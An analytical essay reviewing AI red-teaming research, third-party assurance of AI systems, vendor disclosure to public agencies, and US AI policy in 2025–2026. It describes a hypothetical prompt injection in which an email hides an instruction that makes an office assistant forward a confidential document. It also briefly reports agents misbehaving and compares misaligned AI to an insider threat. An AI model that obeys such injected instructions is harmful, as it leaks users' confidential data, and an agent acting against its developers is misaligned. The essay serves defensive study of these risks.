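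The review compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, recording which stages of an exercise each paper covered. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component. None described the preparatory agreement between testers and host, system scanning, vulnerability analysis, or an attack on conventional software. The cyber papers covered these stages much better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

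The contrast is striking, but the review compares publications, which don't fully record practice. Researchers publish what is new, so an academic with a new jailbreak has little reason to describe a preparatory meeting. Working teams already mix methods more than the counts imply. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, had found an outdated software component in a video-processing product. The review is better evidence that the two groups of researchers rarely learn from each other than that working teams never combine their methods.

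### Testing the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it lies in the AI or in the software around it. A chatbot, a self-driving car and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with limited supervision) each consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Parts that are secure on their own can be insecure in combination, though suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

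A hypothetical office assistant reads incoming email and can send files. An attacker hides an instruction in a message, telling the assistant to forward a confidential document. Security engineers call this a prompt injection. Testing the model alone would show that it sometimes follows hidden instructions, and a separate test of the software might find that every permission works as designed. Only a test of the two together can show whether the document would leave the company. If the software required the user to approve every outgoing file, the same weakness in the model would be much less dangerous.

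Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to look beyond the model, but they propose a broader scope that includes the behavior that emerges as models, users and their surroundings interact. A team could examine every layer of the office assistant's software and still miss, for example, that employees had gradually stopped checking its work.

### Choosing the adversary

Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to base their threat models on reports of real attacks where they can, as cyber red teams do. They also want testers to rank weaknesses by how much damage they could cause and how likely someone is to exploit them. By that standard, much jailbreak research is poorly aimed, because researchers have competed over small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search.

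The recommendation is sound for harms that have already occurred, such as fraud or data theft. It is harder to apply to attacks that nobody has attempted, because there are no incidents from which to estimate their likelihood. The paper allows speculative threat models, especially in research, provided that testers ground them in reality and follow them accurately.

Their 2025 ranking of threats is now a poor guide to what testers should put first. They wrote that misaligned systems, those acting against their developers' intentions, "currently appear to pose very little risk" or showed such behavior only in artificial scenarios, though they added that the concern might grow as agents became more capable. By mid-October 2026, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June of that year. These cases don't all necessarily contradict the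 2025 assessment, because misbehavior can come from a misread instruction as well as from misalignment. Their framework can accommodate the change, because they had already compared a misaligned system to an insider threat, the security term for a trusted employee who turns against an organization.

### Rules of engagement and disclosure

Before a cyber red team starts work, it and the host organization agree on rules of engagement. These set the scope of the test, the threat model, prohibited actions, the testers' legal position, and the timetable for reporting and publishing findings. Sinha and colleagues consider such agreements largely missing from AI red-teaming. Leading AI companies' usage policies often don't protect outsiders who probe their models in good faith, and researchers often skip the usual steps for reporting a flaw responsibly.

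The authors divide the duties between the host and the testers. The host defines the scope and the results it wants, grants reasonable legal protection and allows publication after a grace period. The testers use their experience to help shape the rules, stay within them, demonstrate each flaw and make a fair case for how serious it is. Both then work on the repair. They also settle who will handle coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure for warning affected parties about a flaw before it becomes public.

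Coordination matters because several companies' models can share a flaw. Sinha and colleagues give the example of the training-data attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had already acted on the researchers' warning when Google released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues say only that better coordination could *potentially* have prevented this. They are right to be cautious, because a warning helps only if the company that receives it acts on it. They also call OpenAI's response a patch, although it only made the attack less likely to succeed.

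### Flaws that nobody can patch

Many well-known AI flaws can be reduced but have no known fix, which is a serious problem for the cybersecurity model. Programmers can often repair a conventional software flaw with a small change to the code. By contrast, researchers have worked for more than a decade on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier misreads them, and have made little progress on making classifiers robust. Developers of open-source models also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

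Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers have managed such flaws before. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of defense. They recommend the same for AI, along with designs that don't depend on the model being perfectly secure. They also propose recording a general weakness separately from each instance of it, so that fixing one instance doesn't make the whole class look solved. They add that AI systems are not yet locked into insecure designs, and that regulation or incentives might keep it that way.

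This is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves a gap in the disclosure procedure. A 90-day grace period makes sense when the company can use it to prepare a fix. If no fix is possible, publishing the flaw helps attackers, while keeping it secret leaves customers relying on a product they might otherwise avoid. The authors suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties, but they do not say who should decide when the grace period ends, which is what a company and its critics are most likely to disagree about.

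### Whether AI needs its own institutions

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from software. Supporters of this view have called for separate centers to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. One source the paper cites for this view is Peterson (2025), who argues in *AI Red Teaming* that traditional security measures are not equipped for systems that behave unpredictably and absorb unintended biases. Peterson is a marketing manager at an AI security company, which has an interest in the claim that older tools fall short.

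The authors reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, "the vulnerabilities to each are not", because an attacker takes the easiest route through both. This is persuasive about testing but weaker about institutions, since two teams could test a product together and still send their findings to different reporting centers. The reply also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, where they describe AI failures as harder to predict, explain and repair than ordinary software flaws. Their better argument is that cybersecurity already has trained staff, tools and procedures for disclosure, and expanding them should be quicker and cheaper than starting again.

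They also have a stake in this argument. Three of the seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that publishes CERT's guide to coordinated disclosure and could benefit from an expansion of existing cybersecurity institutions. The argument may still be right, but a policymaker choosing between a new reporting body and an enlarged old one should hear from people connected to neither.

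### Harms without an adversary

Researchers at Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance also wanted AI testers to learn from older red teams, but they drew a different lesson. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues valued the tradition mainly for its critical thinking about why organizations fail. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Much of the work they saw consisted of prompting a finished model until it misbehaved. Members of the public could criticize what a company had already built but had no say in systems still under development. The events also taught participants how models fail, which the researchers considered a benefit in itself.

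Singh and colleagues also found that people used "adversarial" to mean either imitating someone malicious or stress-testing a model for accuracy, fairness or safety. Sinha and colleagues use the first, narrower sense when they call the emulation of adversaries the "defining feature of red-teaming".

The narrower sense fits theft, fraud and sabotage, but many social harms poorly. For example, a recruitment chatbot can give older applicants worse advice without anyone attacking it. Testers could invent a persona for an ordinary applicant, much as Microsoft's team played users in distress, but ranking the harm by its "likelihood of exploitation" would make little sense. They would need to know how many people receive the worse advice and how much it harms them.

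Sinha and colleagues accept that these harms lie outside the usual scope of cybersecurity, which mainly concerns damage to organizations. They recommend consulting psychologists and sociologists when an exercise covers social risks, and offering recovery services to testers who might see disturbing material. Expert advice would improve such a test, but only if the host decided to run it. Under the proposed division of duties, the host sets the scope and the red team must "prioritize the host's goals". The older applicants are not a party to that agreement. If the company leaves age discrimination out of the rules of engagement, its testers can follow the rules without ever testing for it. The rules would need to give affected people, or a regulator acting for them, a way to add harms to the scope before testing starts.

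## Outside assurance, vendor disclosure and US policy, 2025 to 2026

A company that sets the scope of its own red-team exercise can leave out problems it doesn't want to find. In two papers, Heidari and her co-authors considered who should check an AI system and how far outsiders can rely on the company's own account of it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to assess a system from the first idea to daily use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors tell the public agencies that buy from them.

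Neither paper is mainly about red-teaming. Heidari and her Carnegie Mellon colleague Rayid Ghani share last authorship of the first, which has six authors, and she is the last of four authors on the second.

### Why outsiders should do the assessing

Kim and colleagues define third-party assurance as assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Like Feffer and colleagues, they worry about the conflict of interest when employees assess their own company's product. Read literally, their definition would include a company's own audit department, but they clearly mean independent professionals. They acknowledge that a company may not give outsiders the information they need.

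The authors borrow the word "assurance" from accounting, where an auditor checks whether a business's statements are accurate and an assurance professional also examines the processes behind the records. For AI, they say that auditors mostly look for problems in a system after its release, while assurance continues throughout development, may be voluntary, and aims to help the company improve. If the company ignores a recommendation, the assessor finds out why and may suggest something else. This approach may win over companies that would resist an audit, but it offers the public little protection from a company that doesn't want to change.

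Kim and colleagues set five requirements for an assessment. It should cover both the process of building a system and the results, include every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, end in concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that the method is usable and effective. An earlier review by Kuehnert and others found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no such evidence.

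Their prototype has four components, including a responsibility matrix and a set of interview questions. The matrix shows who should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system. The questions are for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

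The third component is a maturity matrix with criteria for grading each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for process and once for outcome. For example, a team that never considered how staff already do a task gets the lowest process grade, and a system that fits the organization worse than the existing arrangement gets the lowest outcome grade. The fourth component is a template for the final report, which includes an overall grade.

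One of the four possible overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is valuable because a company that withholds its model or records can't present the assessment as a pass.

### Two pilots and six experts

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organization with more than 1,000 employees. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

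The interviews uncovered problems that an attack on the finished model would probably have missed. A leader at the firm said the tagging tool came from the "aggressiveness" of a business that wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the project was technically feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for", because the team had not adequately consulted the employees meant to use it. At the housing agency, one user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so departing staff had taken some knowledge of the early decisions with them.

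Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, an assessment may be most valuable while the organization is still deciding whether to build the system. Red-teamers can't do much at that point because they have no system to attack, which is a good reason to treat the two methods as complements.

The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation to six practitioners, found through professional contacts and referrals, and asked for their opinions. Most considered the framework sound and easy to learn. One, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another thought the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI, the kind of system most red-teaming policy concerns.

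This is thin evidence of effectiveness. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they have not yet tested the half of the framework that grades outcomes. They used the first pilot to design the maturity matrix, so only the housing tool comes close to a separate trial. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities and did not follow either organization to see whether it fixed anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the work exploratory. They write that a real test of effectiveness would be a randomized study that followed organizations over several years.

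The money came partly from NIST and partly from a Carnegie Mellon center sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in a market for AI assurance. The researchers reported plenty of criticism of their own framework, so there is no sign that the sponsorship distorted the findings. Still, the next trial would be more convincing if people with no connection to the framework or its sponsors ran it.

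### What vendors tell public agencies

A city that buys software often has only the vendor's description of it, without the records an assurance professional can ask to see. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, tries to improve these descriptions with its AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Vendors write the answers, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

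Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 FactSheets that vendors submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale, using criteria published by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Other vendors gave a score but did not describe the test behind it. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an outsider could not easily repeat or compare them.

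One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't judge the test from that figure alone, just as a regulator can't judge a red-teaming exercise from a statement that a model "was red-teamed". For example, if a vendor tested a city's chatbot on 900 questions about opening hours and 100 about who qualifies for housing aid, the chatbot could score 90% by getting every question about opening hours right and every question about housing aid wrong.

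The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were accurate, so even a FactSheet with top marks would be weak evidence that the product works.

### Why the answers were vague, and how officials used them

Many vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, which is understandable because the registry also works as a marketplace. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Some could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it.

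Agencies wanted to use the forms to judge quality, but the answers rarely contained enough detail, and officials often lacked the expertise to interpret technical ones. Many relied instead on general certifications of a vendor's organizational practices, which don't establish whether a model is biased or suits a particular job. The forms were more useful for starting a conversation with vendors. When a vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", for instance, an official could ask who did the reviewing and what they looked for.

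Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that local governments not treat FactSheets as technical evaluations. They also advise agencies to plan for follow-up questions, share their experiences of vendors with each other, and combine the forms with independent audits, pilot projects or their own tests.

The advice is sensible, but it will help some governments more than others. A large city with a privacy specialist can ask good follow-up questions. A finance specialist in a much smaller city, who told the researchers "I don't care about the programming," may not have known which answers to challenge. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders and volunteered at its meetings, which gave them a close view of the process but may have led them to interpret it more favorably.

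They suspect that mandatory disclosure could have similar problems, although they studied only a voluntary scheme. If they are right, the question bank that Feffer and colleagues proposed for red-teaming has the same weakness, because a company answering in its own words, with nobody checking, would have the same reasons to be vague.

### Carnegie Mellon's measurement center

Some of the NIST money for the assurance study came through the AI Measurement Science and Engineering center (AIMSEC), which Carnegie Mellon and NIST run together. NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million in September 2024 to establish the center, according to the university's announcement. The center develops tools and procedures for evaluating AI and tests them with partners in fields such as finance, education and human services. Its research director is Ramayya Krishnan. Heidari is one of its faculty experts, and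 AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* lists AI red-teaming and risk assessment among her specialties.

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides evaluation into four phases. Evaluators first define the system's goals, data needs and context. They then test the model on existing data to decide whether to test it further. In the third phase, red-teaming, technical and subject experts probe its weaknesses and assumptions. Finally, evaluators run pilots to measure the system's effects on users and communities. The scheme fits Heidari's 2024 warning against relying on red-teaming alone, but the description does not credit her with it.

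Her colleagues have done much of the center's recent work. On 28 September 2026, AIMSEC introduced MARS (Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox), an open-source environment for testing AI systems. In October, Krishnan and two co-authors proposed a national network of accredited testing sites, partly to support organizations that cannot afford testing. Later that month, the center and Microsoft Research held a two-day workshop, planned for 120 people, on shared standards for evaluating AI agents. AIMSEC's announcements don't link Heidari to any of these. Another colleague, Hong Shen, co-wrote a 2026 paper on human expertise in red-teaming, according to AIMSEC's publication list.

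Krishnan also helped to run an earlier workshop on agents at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2025. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) wrote in their summary, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, that agents that do well on safety benchmarks for models often fail under red-teaming. They considered benchmarks a poor substitute for trials in realistic conditions, and warned that if benchmark scores don't predict behavior in use, it is unclear what evidence could support a certificate. They also doubted that grants alone could sustain independent evaluators. The most likely other funders are the companies being evaluated.

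### US policy after Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting requirement for developers.

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an order that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. It also provides for classified benchmarks, according to Mullick's *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026). The framework gives officials no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window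 for Frontier Models* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety, which the vice president presented as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord is nonbinding, and companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

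### Which questions the new policies answer

Feffer and colleagues wrote their question bank more than two years before these policies, so it does not represent Heidari's opinion of them. The questions are still useful for checking what the government and the companies have settled.

| Question | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking? | The government, if the company agrees | An internal team and an external auditor hired by the company |
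| When? | For up to 30 days before release | Team and auditor in place by 31 December 2026 |
| What is the yardstick? | Classified benchmarks | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
| What if a company falls short? | The government cannot block the release | No penalty for missing a deadline |

The commitment to hire auditors goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because the order let companies use their own employees for red-teaming. But a deadline for hiring an auditor leaves open which version of a model the auditor will examine, with what access and for which harms, how much risk is acceptable, and who may read the report. Company boards are due to carry out reviews in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Those reviews could at least make someone senior answerable for repairs.

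The coming standards may fill some of these gaps, but standards for internal controls cover a company's procedures, or what Kim and colleagues call process. A company with excellent procedures could still release a dangerous model. The classified benchmarks in the June order could give officials a consistent measure of what models can do, and secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. But outsiders won't be able to judge whether the tests are any good.

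Independence is also in doubt when companies choose their own auditors. Shortly before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticized basing safety claims on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected. The accord leaves that arrangement in place. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but US law restricts what else those auditors may sell them, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work. AI auditors will need comparable rules. In the meantime, the six companies could publish their auditors' terms of engagement, including the models and harms covered, the access granted, and any limits on what the auditors may disclose.
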